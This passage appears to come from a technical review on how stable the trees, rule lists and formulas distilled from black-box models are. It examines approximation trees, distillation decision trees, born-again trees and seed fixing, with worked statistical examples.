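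How much this matters depends on which split the reader cares about. Zhou and colleagues also copied a forest that predicts reoffending among 7,214 defendants in Florida, so that readers could look for explicit racial bias. Race appears once in the tree's listed splits, at the fourth level, where it divides 918 defendants aged 33 or under with at least five prior offences. Zhou and colleagues did not report how often this split recurred across refits. An auditor would need that figure before drawing a conclusion from whether race appears in the tree.

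### A vote among a hundred stumps

Lu and Lee choose each split by repeated sampling instead of a test. At each node, they generate a pseudo-sample inside the node's limits and fit a stump (a tree with a single split) to it, repeating this about 100 times with fresh samples. They split on the feature that the most stumps chose, using the most common threshold among those stumps. For a numerical feature, this threshold is the peak of a smoothed histogram. They repeat the procedure at the child nodes with slightly smaller pseudo-samples.

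Choosing a feature by vote wastes some of the queries. Suppose the true gap between two splits is 0.001, the standard deviation is 0.5 as before, and each stump gets 1,000 points. One stump picks the wrong split 47% of the time, and a majority of 100 stumps does so 31% of the time. A single stump fitted to all 100,000 points would be wrong 26% of the time. In general, a vote on a near tie is about as reliable as one stump fitted to 64% of the same points. But voting also gives the analyst a vote count, and a result of 53 to 47 shows that the two splits were close.

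For thresholds, repetition works better than one larger sample. For the earlier network whose output is $x+z/2$, the threshold from one stump fitted to 1,000 points has a 95% margin of 0.07. Fitting one stump to 100,000 points reduces this to 0.015, but averaging the thresholds of 100 stumps fitted to 1,000 points each reduces it to 0.007. The error shrinks with the square root of the number of stumps averaged, but only with the cube root of the sample size when fitting a single stump.

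Lu and Lee take the most common threshold instead of the average because outliers affect it less. This is less precise because the peak of a histogram of 100 values varies about three times as much as their mean, which gives a margin of roughly 0.02 here. But it is safer when two thresholds tie, as in the earlier example with an output of $x^2$, where the tied thresholds average close to zero, the worst place to split.

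The procedure requires many queries to the teacher. Lu and Lee consider 60,000 points sufficient for teachers with fewer than 20 continuous features, and fitting 100 stumps, each to its own sample of that size, takes six million queries per node. They therefore stabilize only the upper splits, which people will read, and grow large ordinary subtrees below them to keep the predictions close to the teacher's. In the preprint, they also suggest growing a single branch when only one region of the inputs matters.

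To decide where the readable part of this hybrid tree should end, they use an explanation index,

$$XI_i=\frac{(n_i/n)\,\Delta_i}{\Delta_{\text{tree}}},$$

where $n_i/n$ is the share of real records that reach split $i$, $\Delta_i$ is the improvement in the splitting score there, and $\Delta_{\text{tree}}$ is the weighted total for all the stabilized splits and ordinary subtrees. For the loan network at the start, the split on missed payments has an index of 88%. The income split among applicants who missed a payment has 11%, and the other income split has 1%. In their housing example, Lu and Lee stop stabilizing once the indices add up to more than 70%. Under that rule the loan tree would have one stabilized split, and income would appear only in the part that nobody reads.

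### What the distillation decision tree achieved

In a simulation, Lu and Lee trained a random forest on 50 points from a complicated function of two features, then distilled the forest into a tree with nine stabilized splits. At eight of the splits, all 100 stumps chose the same feature, and at the other, 97% did. The thresholds also fell within narrow ranges.

These percentages measure agreement among stumps at one node after the algorithm has fixed the splits above it, so they are not comparable with the 86 out of 100 for the depression questionnaire. Lu and Lee did not count how often rerunning the whole algorithm produces the same tree. The votes are so one-sided that a rerun would almost certainly choose the same features, but a problem with only two features has few chances for a near tie.

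They also compared each tree's predictions with those of a reference tree fitted to all 2,601 points of the function. Over 100 repetitions, the median squared error was 12.1 for the distilled tree and 20.3 for a tree grown directly on the 50 points. Much of this gain presumably comes from the forest's good estimate of the function rather than from the stabilization.

In the case studies, the readable part depends strongly on the teacher. On 506 records of Boston house prices, the forest had a squared error of 10.9 on test data, its student 14.9, a linear regression 23.2 and an ordinary tree 24.9. The stabilized splits of the forest's student had a combined explanation index of 74.5%, and the three most important features were the share of lower-status residents, the number of rooms and air pollution. When Lu and Lee copied a support vector machine (a classifier or regression model that usually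 has a smooth output) trained on the same data, the index was only 26.3%, and crime replaced pollution among the top three features.

This is a reason for caution with neural networks, whose outputs are also usually smooth. A few splits can capture much of a forest's stepwise output, but a tree distilled from a network may need many more to reach 70%, and each split would have to be stable.

In the second study, the teacher was a random survival forest trained on 481 heart-attack patients. The student ranked patients by survival as well as the forest did, with a concordance of 0.797 for both, compared with 0.766 for a standard Cox regression. One split, on whether the patient had cardiogenic shock, accounted for 84.1% of the index, and the next, at age 67, accounted for 3.9%.

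### Sampling inside the nodes without a test

*Interpreting Blackbox Models via Model Extraction* (Bastani, Kim and Bastani, 2017) had already drawn a fresh pseudo-sample at each node, but with a fixed size and without a test or a vote. The method first fits a mixture of Gaussian clusters to the training data, with independent features within each cluster. To sample inside a node, it calculates how much of each cluster lies within the node's limits, picks a cluster with probability proportional to that amount, and draws each feature from the cluster's normal distribution, truncated at those limits.

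Every generated point therefore lands in the node. Sampling from the whole distribution and discarding points that miss the node is simpler, but deep in the tree it discards nearly all of its draws. If one input in 1,000 reaches a node, obtaining 1,000 points there takes about a million draws.

Bastani and colleagues prove that as the number of pseudo-samples grows, their tree's predictions converge to those of the tree that greedy splitting would produce from unlimited data. The proof assumes that no two splits tie exactly. It gives no rate of convergence, so an analyst cannot use it to choose a sample size.

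Bastani and colleagues tested stability with a random forest that predicts diabetes risk from 384 features. They extracted ten trees from the forest and, for each pair of trees, counted the share of corresponding nodes with the same feature and threshold. The average share was 0.52 with 2,000 points and 0.67 with 20,000, compared with 0.22 and 0.25 for an older method that discards misses. They attribute the difference between the methods to the larger number of samples behind each split, as in Zhou and colleagues' comparison. Still, a third of the nodes differed even with 20,000 points. This suggests that a fixed sample size leaves many near ties unresolved, although requiring identical thresholds is strict for a feature such as age.

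### Where the generated inputs lie

All of these methods stabilize the tree for one distribution of inputs. A different distribution can produce an equally stable tree with different splits. Suppose a bank's network predicts the probability of default from two features, whether an applicant is retired and whether the applicant is under 30. One third of real applicants are retired, one third are under 30, and nobody is both. The network still returns a probability for retired applicants under 30, but that value is arbitrary because the training data included no such applicants.

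| Retired | Under 30 | Network | Real share | Features drawn independently | Uniform |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| no | no | 0.20 | 1/3 | 4/9 | 1/4 |
| yes | no | 0.30 | 1/3 | 2/9 | 1/4 |
| no | yes | 0.50 | 1/3 | 2/9 | 1/4 |
| yes | yes | 0.05 | 0 | 1/9 | 1/4 |

On real applicants, the split on age reduces the squared error 25 times as much as the split on retirement. If the analyst draws the two features independently, as TREPAN does, the age split reduces it only twice as much. Under uniform sampling, the retirement split reduces it 49 times as much as the age split. With a reasonably large uniform pseudo-sample, every refit would therefore put retirement at the root because of the network's outputs for applicants who do not exist.

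Lu and Lee sample uniformly within the range of the observed data, which simplifies their proofs and covers the teacher across that whole range. Two nodes in the support vector machine's student contained no real houses, and Lu and Lee advise readers to ignore those branches. The forest's student predicts a price of about $25,500 for a house with seven or more rooms in a poorer area, less than for a smaller house in a richer area. Lu and Lee point out that only 1.2% of the records, or about six houses, support that branch. They address the problem by printing the share of real records at every node, which any analyst can do.

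Removing empty branches afterwards does not fully solve the problem, because the empty regions have already influenced the splits above them. In the earlier example with near-copy features, only 4% of uniformly drawn pairs fall where real pairs do, so the other 96% largely determine the choice of split.

Zhou and colleagues generate records by adding noise to real ones. These records stay closer to the data, but how close depends on the amount of noise. In their experiments, a categorical feature moved to a neighbouring category with probability 1/7. If they applied this to all 88 depression questions, a generated patient would differ from the real one on about 13 answers.

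Adding noise also cannot make up for a lack of real records in the deeper nodes. One split in the published depression tree rests on 28 patients. At the cap of 500,000 points, the algorithm would create almost 18,000 variants of each patient. The split may well be the same on every refit, but it could change if the study had recruited 28 other people. Bastani and colleagues' clusters lie between the extremes because they preserve broad correlations but lose those within a cluster.

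Noisy copies of real records seem the best default for explaining how a network treats actual cases. Uniform sampling suits other purposes, such as finding out how the network would behave on unusual inputs. Either way, growing a second tree on data from another distribution shows which splits depend on that choice.

### Tests with neural networks as teachers

These algorithms work with any teacher, except for an optional rule that Zhou and colleagues use to limit a tree's depth. But there is very little direct evidence on neural networks beyond the one with five hidden units described at the start. Lu and Lee designed their method for teachers trained on about a thousand records, and their teachers were forests, a support vector machine and a weighted combination of eight models. They warn that one global tree may explain a deep network inefficiently.

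Bastani and colleagues extracted trees from neural networks on five data sets. Each tree matched its network more closely than an ordinary tree fitted to the network's outputs on the training data. Fidelity rose from 0.964 to 0.997 for skin diseases and from 0.949 to 0.956 for breast cancer. They did not repeat the stability test on these networks.

In the workshop paper *Interpretability via Model Extraction*, Bastani, Kim and Bastani (2017) trained ten forests and ten networks to identify the origin of wines and extracted one tree from each. The same feature was at the root of 19 of the 20 trees. The paper calls it alcohol, but thresholds between 574 and 1,000 cannot be percentages, so the label is probably wrong. Another feature, labelled chlorides, appeared near the top of the tree almost only when the network predicted poorly.

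The experiment shows that a root split can survive retraining, and that some differences between trees reflect real differences between their teachers. Because each of these trees had a different teacher, it cannot show how much the students of one network vary. The same paper found such differences between teachers among forests that predict school grades. Gender appeared in seven of the ten trees distilled from them. When gender was changed, the predictions of the forests behind those seven trees shifted by 0.49 grade points on average, compared with 0.25 for the other three.

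Tree regularization instead changes the network during training so that a small tree can imitate it. *Beyond Sparsity* (2017) reports ten training runs from random starting weights on a simulated data set. With a strong penalty, seven of the ten gave trees of the same structure, and the other three mostly added branches. With a weak penalty, the trees varied widely in size and shape. The strong-penalty result is encouraging for someone who can still choose how to train the network, but it does not help an auditor who has to explain an existing one.

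Recent comparisons have not filled the gap. *Interpreting Random Forests* (Mairhöfer, Krause and colleagues, 2026) compared 12 methods on 11 simulated settings and 67 real data sets. All the teachers were forests, and the methods included neither the approximation tree nor the distillation decision tree.

The missing experiment is to fix one realistic network, grow 100 approximation trees from it, and count the distinct structures. With six-layer trees and a cap of 500,000 points per split, this would take at most 1.55 billion queries. That is feasible for a small network on tabular data that runs on the analyst's own computer, but probably not for one whose provider charges for each query.

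## Testing whole students instead of single splits

The approximation tree can test each split separately because CART chooses splits one at a time. Algorithms that fit rule lists or formulas don't make a similar sequence of small choices. Zhou, Xu and Hooker therefore compare finished students with one another in *A Generic Approach for Statistical Stability in Model Distillation* (2022), an early version of their paper on reproducible distillation. This comparison requires no access to the fitting algorithm.

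### Ranking finished students

With the teacher fixed, the analyst sets a starting size $n$ for the pseudo-sample, a cap on that size and an error rate $\alpha$. The method then runs in rounds:

1. Generate many candidate students, none more complex than a set limit.
2. Group them into structure classes, ignoring thresholds and coefficients.
3. Draw a new pseudo-sample of $n$ points and keep, from each class, the candidate with the lowest average loss on it.
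4. Take the best of these as the leader, and estimate for each rival the chance that a fresh pseudo-sample would put the rival ahead.
5. Stop if these chances add up to less than $\alpha$ or if $n$ has reached the cap. Otherwise return to step 1 with a larger $n$.

The loss in their experiments is cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability that the student gives to the teacher's predicted class. If the teacher predicts "default" and the student gives default a probability of 0.8, the loss is 0.22. At a probability of 0.4 it is 0.92. (The preprint prints the formula without its minus sign, which would make the worst student win.)

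For a leader $S_k$, a rival $S_j$ and a teacher $F$, the loss gap and the chance of a reversal are

$$\hat d_j=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\big[\ell(F(x_i),S_j(x_i))-\ell(F(x_i),S_k(x_i))\big],\qquad p_j=\Phi\!\left(-\frac{\sqrt n\,\hat d_j}{\sqrt2\,\hat\sigma_j}\right),$$

where $\hat\sigma_j$ is the standard deviation of the bracketed differences. The arithmetic is that of the single-split test of Zhou and colleagues, with the loss of a whole student in place of the Gini score of a split.

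When the students are trees, a leaf that held only one class during fitting gives the other class a probability of zero, so a single point of that other class makes the cross-entropy infinite. Software usually avoids this by replacing zero with a tiny number. If that number is $10^{-15}$, one such point still adds as much loss as about 155 points with a loss of 0.22 each. A few points can then decide which tree has the lower loss, and the normal approximation becomes doubtful.

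To choose the next sample size, the analyst holds the observed gaps and standard deviations fixed and raises $n$ in steps, for example of 10%, until the projected sum falls below $\alpha$. Suppose two rivals trail by 0.015 and 0.03 at 1,000 points, with $\hat\sigma=0.5$ for both. Their chances of overtaking the leader are 25% and 9%, and the sum drops below 5% at 6,100 points. This search also works when the sum starts above one, where the enlargement formula for single splits gives no answer.

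The calculation treats the candidates as fixed, but a real rerun generates new candidates as well as a new comparison sample. A tolerance of 5% therefore covers only some of the ways two runs can differ. Selecting the best tree in each class also slightly favours common structures, because a class with 60 trees has more chances of a lucky score than a class with three.

### Where the candidates come from

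For trees, Zhou and colleagues draw 100 pseudo-samples, fit an ordinary CART tree to each, and keep the tree that copies the teacher most closely.

Falling rule lists, which are if-then lists with decreasing risks, come from a Bayesian algorithm. It starts with one list and repeatedly proposes random changes, and it is more likely to accept a change when the new list fits well. The lists it visits serve as candidates. One list for the mammography data gives a 90% risk of malignancy to patients aged 60 or over with an ill-defined margin, 82% to other patients with an irregular shape, 45% to remaining patients with a spiculated (spiky) margin, and 6% to everyone else. The search often stays near its starting point, so the analysts ran ten searches on different pseudo-samples and took 1,000 lists from each.

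Symbolic regression looks for a mathematical formula. For the loan network at the start, the formula

$$0.10+0.50\,m+0.10\,w+0.20\,mw,$$

with $m=1$ for a missed payment and $w=1$ for a low income, reproduces all four probabilities, including the interaction that the additive student missed. The search imitates evolution. It starts from random formulas, changes and recombines them, keeps the most accurate, and repeats this for many generations. The candidates were the 10,000 formulas in the last generation.

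Symbolic regression can also use a neural network as its teacher. In *AI-Aristotle*, neural networks first learned an unknown term in the equations for how a drug moves through the body. *AI-Aristotle* then applied two symbolic regression packages, PySR and gplearn (which Zhou and colleagues also used), to find formulas for that term. The formulas agreed closely with the true term, which is good evidence of accuracy but doesn't measure how often a refit returns the same formula.

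### Results with random forests as teachers

Zhou and colleagues trained one random forest on each of two medical data sets and kept both forests fixed. The mammography data describe 961 breast masses, and the breast cancer data contain 30 continuous measurements of cell nuclei from each of 569 tissue samples. For the rule lists, they used only ten of these measurements, divided into bins. They repeated the whole procedure 100 times with new seeds, each time starting at 1,000 points, with a cap of 100,000 and an error rate of 5%. Trees had at most three levels and lists at most three rules. For comparison, they ran 100 repeats fixed at 1,000 points.

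| Data | Student | Commonest structure, before | After | Two runs match, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mammography | Tree | 44% | 100% | 27–28% | 100% |
| Mammography | Rule list | 21% | 94% | 12–19% | 89% |
| Mammography | Formula | 66% | 83% | 47% | 70% |
| Breast cancer | Tree | 11% | 94% | 2–4% | 89% |
| Breast cancer | Rule list | 33% | 100% | 16–19% | 100% |
| Breast cancer | Formula | 48% | 95% | 26–27% | 90% |

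The last two columns are calculated from the published shares using the matching formula given earlier. The ranges allow for runs whose structures Zhou and colleagues did not list.

The most common mammography rule list changed after stabilization, so the rise from 21% to 94% compares two different lists. At 1,000 points, the most common list appeared in 21 of 100 runs and began with the rule about older patients with an ill-defined margin. After stabilization, it appeared in only one of 100 runs. The list that reached 94% starts with irregular shape and had been third at 1,000 points, with 19%. Taking the most frequent list from many small refits would therefore have given the wrong list, although 21 and 19 runs out of 100 are too close to rank.

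The search allowed multiplication, but the most common formulas were all weighted sums of features, so the formula students were in effect linear models without interactions. Zhou and colleagues observe that the three kinds of student selected similar features on the mammography data. Irregular shape and an age of at least 60 appear in the winning tree, list and formula, but a spiculated margin appears only in the tree and the list.

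### The larger sample or the test?

The stabilized runs used the test and could also use up to 100 times as many points, so the comparison does not separate the two effects. Runs with a large fixed pseudo-sample and no test would have separated them, but Zhou and colleagues did not include any.

The mammography trees allow a rough answer. Their four most common structures, which made up 91 of the 100 runs at 1,000 points, differ only in whether the tree tests for an irregular shape before or after a sharply defined margin, and in which of two age bands it uses at one bottom split. The shape came first in 64 of those 91 runs, and the more common age band appeared in 62. If these two choices were independent, the four structures would be expected to appear 44, 20, 18 and 9 times, which matches the observed counts.

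The usual option wins each choice about 70% of the time at 1,000 points, so the true gap is about half a standard error. At 10,000 points the same gap is about 1.6 standard errors, and the usual option would win both choices in about 89% of runs. At 100,000 points the gap is about five standard errors, and practically every run would agree. Refitting on a large pseudo-sample would therefore probably have raised the 44% to nearly 100% without any test.

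A stronger reason to credit the larger sample comes from trees that swap the first two tests. These trees sort patients into the same eight groups, so their predictions are identical except for small errors in the fitted leaves. Their true loss gap is essentially zero, and the loss test could not separate them with any amount of data. Yet all 100 stabilized runs put the shape first. CART must have fixed the order while growing the candidates, because at the root it compares the two features directly, and there the gap is not zero. With enough points, all the candidates have the same order, so the loss test no longer has to compare the tied trees. This explanation assumes that the candidate trees also received larger samples in later rounds, which fits Zhou and colleagues' remark that a later round can find structures missing from an earlier one.

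The test is still useful because an analyst rarely knows in advance whether 5,000 or 500,000 points will be enough, and a failed test is a reason to continue sampling. For the mammography data, though, the analyst could have avoided sampling. Four categories of shape, five of margin, four age bands and two levels of density allow only 160 combinations, or about a thousand with the radiologist's overall score included. A forest or a network can classify all of them in a moment, and the exact loss of every student can then be calculated from how often the generator produces each combination.

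The procedure would be the same for a neural network because it uses only the teacher's outputs, but the shares in the table may not apply. Unlike a forest, a network can have a slanted boundary between two classes, which a tree has to approximate with a staircase of splits. Many different staircases fit about equally well, so near ties between structures may be more common. Thresholds also settle slowly under a smooth network, but this does not make the student less stable by this measure because structure classes ignore thresholds.

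### Structures missing from the candidates

The sum of p-values covers only the structures the search has found, so a search that returned the same structure 100 times would pass immediately with a sum of zero, even if a better structure existed.

Zhou and colleagues varied the number of candidates and found that the method stabilizes poorly with too few. For trees, ten were enough for good results. If a structure makes up 11% of refits, as the leading breast cancer tree did at 1,000 points, a set of ten candidates will lack it 31% of the time, while a set of 100 almost never will. Larger pseudo-samples make the leading structure more common among the candidates, which corrects early misses.

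Formulas needed at least 10,000 candidates. Zhou and colleagues attribute this to the evolutionary search, which can settle on a poor family of formulas when the population is small. Formulas in the same generation also share ancestors, so 10,000 of them may contain far fewer independent attempts than 100 separately grown trees.

This probably explains why the mammography formulas reached only 83%. At 1,000 points, the leading formula won 66 runs and the runner-up won 16. If sampling error in the ranking were the only cause, the leader would win nearly every run at 100,000 points, but the runner-up still won 10. Runs that stopped before the cap had passed a 5% test, which does not easily account for the 17% of runs that ended with a different formula. More likely, some searches never produced the leading formula, or produced it with poor coefficients. More independent searches might help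 with that, but more queries to the teacher would not.

### Student complexity and the cap

Zhou and colleagues also derive a theorem on how the required sample grows with the complexity of the students. For each pair of candidates, they divide the true loss gap by its standard deviation $\sigma$, and they call the smallest of these ratios $S^*$. With $N$ candidates and normally distributed loss gaps, the chance that a round ends without a decision is less than

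$$N\sqrt{\frac8\pi\log\frac{N}{2\alpha}}\;\exp\!\left[-\frac12\left(\sqrt n\,S^*-2\sqrt{\log\frac{N}{2\alpha}}\right)^{2}\right]$$

once $n$ is large enough. In words, the closest pair has to be far enough apart, measured in standard errors, to outweigh the number of comparisons. A more complex student hurts twice, because it increases $N$ and makes the closest pair closer. As with single splits, the size of the gap matters far more than the number of rivals.

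For a gap of 0.01 with $\sigma=0.5$, $S^*$ is 0.02. With 100 candidates and $\alpha=5\%$, the bound guarantees a decision 95% of the time at about 226,000 points. Zhou and colleagues put the number of possible trees of depth $C$ on $d$ features at the order of $2^{d^C}$, which is about $10^{400}$ for 11 features and depth three. This is far too high, because a full tree of depth three has seven splits, each of which can use any of the 11 features, so there are at most $11^7$ structures, or about 19 million. (The feature codes suggest that the mammography data have at least 12 features, which raises the figure to 36 million.) In general, the maximum is $d^{\,2^C-1}$. If every possible structure were a candidate, the bound would require about 600,000 points with the correct count and 27 million with the published one.

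The theorem has limited practical use because $S^*$ covers every pair of students, including pairs of poor students that nobody would choose. One exact tie, such as the one between the two reordered mammography trees, makes $S^*$ zero and the bound uninformative. Zhou and colleagues take the weak bound for complex students to mean that the procedure will probably need another round, but a weak lower bound on the chance of stopping does not show that stopping is unlikely.

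The theorem also limits the next sample size, $n'$:

$$n'<4n\log n\;N^2\log\frac{N}{2\alpha}.$$

For 100 candidates and a current size of 1,000, this allows a next size of up to 1.9 billion. According to the theorem, the limit holds "with high probability", but for very close candidates the proof guarantees a probability of only about 70% at 1,000 points.

When Zhou and colleagues raised the depth limit to seven on the breast cancer data, stabilization no longer made the trees noticeably more consistent. They explain that the candidates all performed about equally well and that the test required more points than they could generate. A full tree of that depth has 127 splits. For the whole tree to recur in 94% of runs, as the depth-three tree did, each split would have to repeat 99.95% of the time on average.

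Two features of the method make this harder. First, a pseudo-sample of 100,000 points spread evenly over a tree of depth seven gives each split at the bottom about 1,560 points, whereas the approximation tree could draw up to 500,000 for every split. Second, there are too few candidate trees. If 100 deep trees all have different structures, another run will probably produce 100 others, and the two runs then cannot select the same tree, even with a larger comparison sample.

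The analyst chooses the cap on sample size. Zhou and colleagues report that a higher cap gives more consistent trees at a given depth, and that deeper trees need a higher one. *Risk mitigation in algorithmic accountability* used a million artificial points to copy a gradient-boosted model (a sum of many small trees) into trees of one to three levels, but that was a single copy. If each of 100 candidates gets its own sample, a round at a cap of a million points takes about 100 million queries, so an analyst who pays for each query may do better to keep the student small.

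### Generating the features independently

Most of the experiments generated inputs by adding noise to real records. Zhou and colleagues also tried drawing each feature separately from a normal distribution, apparently on the breast cancer data. Their text names the mammography data, but the results are labelled as breast cancer, and normal distributions suit continuous measurements. The trees became more stable at depth three, but at greater depths they were about as stable as before or slightly less so. Zhou and colleagues suggest that independent sampling explores more combinations of features and so separates the candidates better, although the differences may lie where real cases never occur.

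The change may have been small because the ordinary generator already added a lot of noise. Its bandwidth, which for a normal kernel is the standard deviation of the noise, was 2. If the measurements were first rescaled to a standard deviation of 1, this noise would reduce the correlation between a nucleus's radius and its perimeter from about 0.99 to 0.2. If they were in their original units, the noise would hardly alter the area but would push about 94% of the generated values for concave points outside the observed range.

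The stabilized tree raises the same suspicion. It tests the radius first, the perimeter on both branches, and then either the area or the concave points. In real nuclei, the radius almost determines the perimeter and the area, so a tree that has split on one gains little by splitting on the others. The extra tests may mostly reflect the forest's predictions for artificial nuclei whose radius and perimeter do not match.

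## Fixed seeds, born-again trees and representative trees

The procedures described so far use extra queries to find a tree that a fresh pseudo-sample would reproduce. There are quicker ways to get the same tree twice. An analyst can fix the random seed, compute an exact copy of the teacher, pick the most typical tree from a large collection, or train a second network to convert the teacher network's weights into a tree. These methods differ greatly in how much randomness they remove.

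### Fixing the seed

A seed is the number that starts a program's random number generator. If the analyst keeps it fixed, the program generates the same inputs, draws the same class labels and breaks ties the same way, so a second run on the same network gives the same tree.

Suppose, as in the earlier near tie, that income is truly better than rent at the root by 0.01, with a standard deviation of 0.5. Two analysts explain the same network with 1,000 generated points each, one using seed 1 and the other seed 2, and both run their program twice as a check. (The leads in the table are invented, but ordinary for this sample size.)

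| Seed | Run | Income's lead over rent | Feature at the root |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | first | 0.018 | income |
| 1 | second | 0.018 | income |
| 2 | first | −0.006 | rent |
| 2 | second | −0.006 | rent |

Both analysts can truthfully report perfect reproducibility, even though their trees use different features. They cannot discover this by rerunning the program, because the same seed reproduces the same sampling error. Trees from two different seeds disagree about 39% of the time, as do any two refits in that example.

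So a fixed seed hides the variation without reducing it. It also makes it easy to choose a convenient tree. In this example, 26% of seeds put rent at the root, so an analyst who tries ten seeds has a 95% chance of finding at least one such tree and can publish it with a seed that anyone can verify. Reporting the seed is still good practice because it lets others rebuild the published tree, but measuring stability requires many seeds.

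### Two kinds of born-again tree

The name "born-again tree" comes from a 1996 technical report by Breiman and Shang. *Born-Again Tree Ensembles* (Vidal, Pacheco and Schiffer, 2020) reports that they used an ensemble of trees to create a data set, then fitted a single new tree to it that came close to the ensemble's accuracy. This is ordinary distillation with a large pseudo-sample, and it would work the same way for a neural network. The generated inputs are still random, but with so many points they affect only the choice between splits that are almost exactly tied.

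Vidal and colleagues also use the name "born-again tree" for the smallest tree that gives the same class as the ensemble on every possible input. Computing it requires no pseudo-sample, so there is no sampling error. *Unboxing Tree Ensembles for interpretability* (2023) describes born-again trees in general as mirroring an ensemble over its whole feature space, but only Vidal and colleagues' exact version guarantees this.

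### Computing the smallest exact tree

A tree ensemble's prediction can change only at the thresholds in its trees. These thresholds divide the feature space into a grid of cells, and the ensemble predicts one class throughout each cell. A single tree that uses the same thresholds can therefore reproduce the ensemble's predictions exactly.

To find the smallest such tree, Vidal and colleagues use dynamic programming, which solves each subproblem once and stores the answer. Their subproblems are regions, meaning rectangular blocks of cells. If $\Phi(R)$ is the depth of the shallowest exact tree for region $R$, then

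$$\Phi(R)=\begin{cases}0 & \text{if all cells in } R \text{ have the same class,}\\[2pt] \min_s\big[1+\max\{\Phi(R_s^{\text{left}}),\Phi(R_s^{\text{right}})\}\big] & \text{otherwise,}\end{cases}$$

where $s$ runs over the thresholds that cut $R$ in two.

For example, suppose three trees vote on a loan. The first votes to approve applicants who have never missed a payment, the second votes to approve applicants whose income is not low, and the third always votes to refuse. The majority approves only applicants who pass both tests. If the new tree splits first on missed payments, it refuses everyone who has missed one, which takes a subtree of depth 0, and splits the rest on income, which takes a subtree of depth 1. The whole tree therefore has depth 2. Splitting on income first gives the same depth, and no tree of depth 1 reproduces the majority vote exactly.

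The obstacle is the number of regions. Ten features with nine thresholds each give 10 billion cells and about $2.5\times10^{17}$ regions. The algorithm can shorten the search because a region never needs a deeper tree than any region that contains it. As a threshold moves up, the left part grows and the right part shrinks, so the depth needed for the left part never falls and the depth needed for the right part never rises. The algorithm can therefore find the best threshold on a feature by binary search. It also stops searching a region as soon as its bounds show that no remaining split could do better.

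These shortcuts do not always help, because the problem is NP-hard, so no known algorithm solves every instance efficiently. Vidal and colleagues prove this with 3-SAT, which asks whether some assignment of true and false satisfies a list of $k$ clauses with three terms each. They turn each clause into a small tree that votes "true" when the clause holds, and add $k-1$ trees that always vote "false". The ensemble predicts "true" only when all $k$ clauses hold. If no assignment satisfies them all, the smallest exact tree is a single "false" leaf, so an algorithm that could always find the smallest exact tree quickly could also solve 3-SAT quickly.

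The same argument shows that even checking whether a given tree matches an ensemble is NP-hard. Vidal and Ferry point out that comparing two single trees is easy, because a program only has to inspect their leaves.

### How large the exact trees are

Vidal and colleagues tested the algorithm on random forests of ten trees, each at most three levels deep. For each of six data sets, they trained ten forests, each on a different 90% of the data. The table shows the results when the algorithm minimizes the number of leaves.

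| Data set | Leaves in the forest | Leaves in the exact tree | Range over ten forests | Leaves after pruning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer | 61 | 890 | 321–1,717 | 23 |
| Seeds | 56 | 215 | 60–361 | 14 |
| Diabetes | 54 | 170 | 50–345 | 31 |
| Credit (FICO) | 47 | 39 | 4–107 | 12 |
| Reoffending (COMPAS) | 47 | 37 | 10–105 | 11 |
| Pulsars (HTRU2) | 43 | 12 | 3–19 | 6 |

A tree with 890 leaves is too large to read, and these were very small forests. Most of the leaves describe inputs that never occur, such as a pregnant man, where the ensemble's votes still combine in complicated ways. Vidal and colleagues therefore prune every split that has no training records on one side. In the version that minimizes depth, pruning lowered average accuracy only from 80.4% to 80.3%. However, the pruned tree no longer matches the forest everywhere, and it depends directly on the training records,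 since a single record can keep a split in the tree.

Vidal and Ferry describe a related compromise that requires an exact match only in plausible regions, such as those that contain data. The analyst then has to justify the choice of region.

The range column matters most for stability. Any two of the ten forests for a data set shared about 89% of their training records, yet the exact tree for the credit data had 4 leaves for one forest and 107 for another. Exact copying removes the variance that comes from fitting a tree to generated inputs, but it reproduces every difference between teachers, including differences in regions with no real cases.

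### Is the smallest tree unique?

Like the toy network, the vote in the loan example has two equally small exact trees, which differ in the feature they test first. If approval depended on ten such conditions, the tree could test them in any order, giving about 3.6 million smallest trees. Vidal and colleagues use a family of such ensembles to show how deep an exact tree may have to be.

Their program breaks ties between trees by checking features in column order and taking the first split that reaches the minimum. Running it again gives the same tree, but swapping two columns of the data can put a different feature at the root. An auditor who treats the root as the most important feature could therefore be misled by the column order, even though the tree is a perfect copy.

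Minimizing the number of leaves took about four minutes on average and 23 minutes on the breast cancer data, and the time grows exponentially with the number of features. The faster version of the algorithm reintroduces randomness by drawing 1,000 random cells in each region and splitting where the information gain is largest. If all the sampled cells have the same class, it uses an integer program to check whether the rest do too, and continues splitting if they do not. It took 0.28 seconds on average, and its trees were about 23% deeper than the shallowest possible. All its trees match the ensemble exactly, but two runs can produce different trees because a sample of 1,000 cells, like a pseudo-sample of 1,000 points, is too small to reliably settle near ties between splits.

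### Exact trees for neural networks

Vidal and colleagues write that an exact copy of a neural network is typically not achievable. However, a tree with more complicated tests and leaves can exactly copy a ReLU network, which is a common type. A ReLU unit computes a weighted sum of its inputs and outputs that sum if it is positive, or zero otherwise. Once we know which hidden units are on, the network's raw score is a weighted sum of the features. An exact tree can therefore test the hidden units one after another and put a linear formula in each leaf.

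Such a tree is of no use to a reader. Each test asks whether a weighted sum of all the features is positive, so a single node already holds as many numbers as there are features. The number of leaves is a worse problem. With $d$ features and one hidden layer of $m$ units, the tree may need up to

$$\sum_{i=0}^{d}\binom{m}{i}$$

leaves. For ten features that is 616,666 leaves with 20 hidden units and about 19 trillion with 100. Real networks often have fewer regions than this maximum, but the tree is still only the network written out case by case.

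If each test may use only one feature, usually no tree reproduces the network exactly. Suppose a network approves applicants when $x_1+x_2>1$, with both features distributed uniformly and independently between 0 and 1. A tree can only approximate the slanted boundary $x_1+x_2=1$ with a staircase. With $k$ equal steps, it disagrees with the network on a share $1/(4k)$ of inputs, so reducing disagreement to 1% takes 25 steps and about 50 leaves. No finite number of leaves reduces it to zero.

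The exception is a network whose inputs can take only a few values. The dynamic program works for any classifier that assigns a single class to each cell, not only for ensembles. Ten yes/no features give 1,024 cells and 59,049 regions, which a computer can easily handle. For a small network on binned data, an analyst could therefore compute the smallest exact tree of its decisions and eliminate sampling error. The tree might still be too large to read, and the ties would remain.

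### Choosing a central tree

An analyst can grow many trees and keep the most typical one. Banerjee, Ding and Noone (2012) proposed this for bagged trees in *Identifying representative trees from ensembles*. They calculate each tree's average distance from all the others and choose the tree with the smallest average. The distance between two trees can be based on the features they use, how they group patients into leaves, or their predictions.

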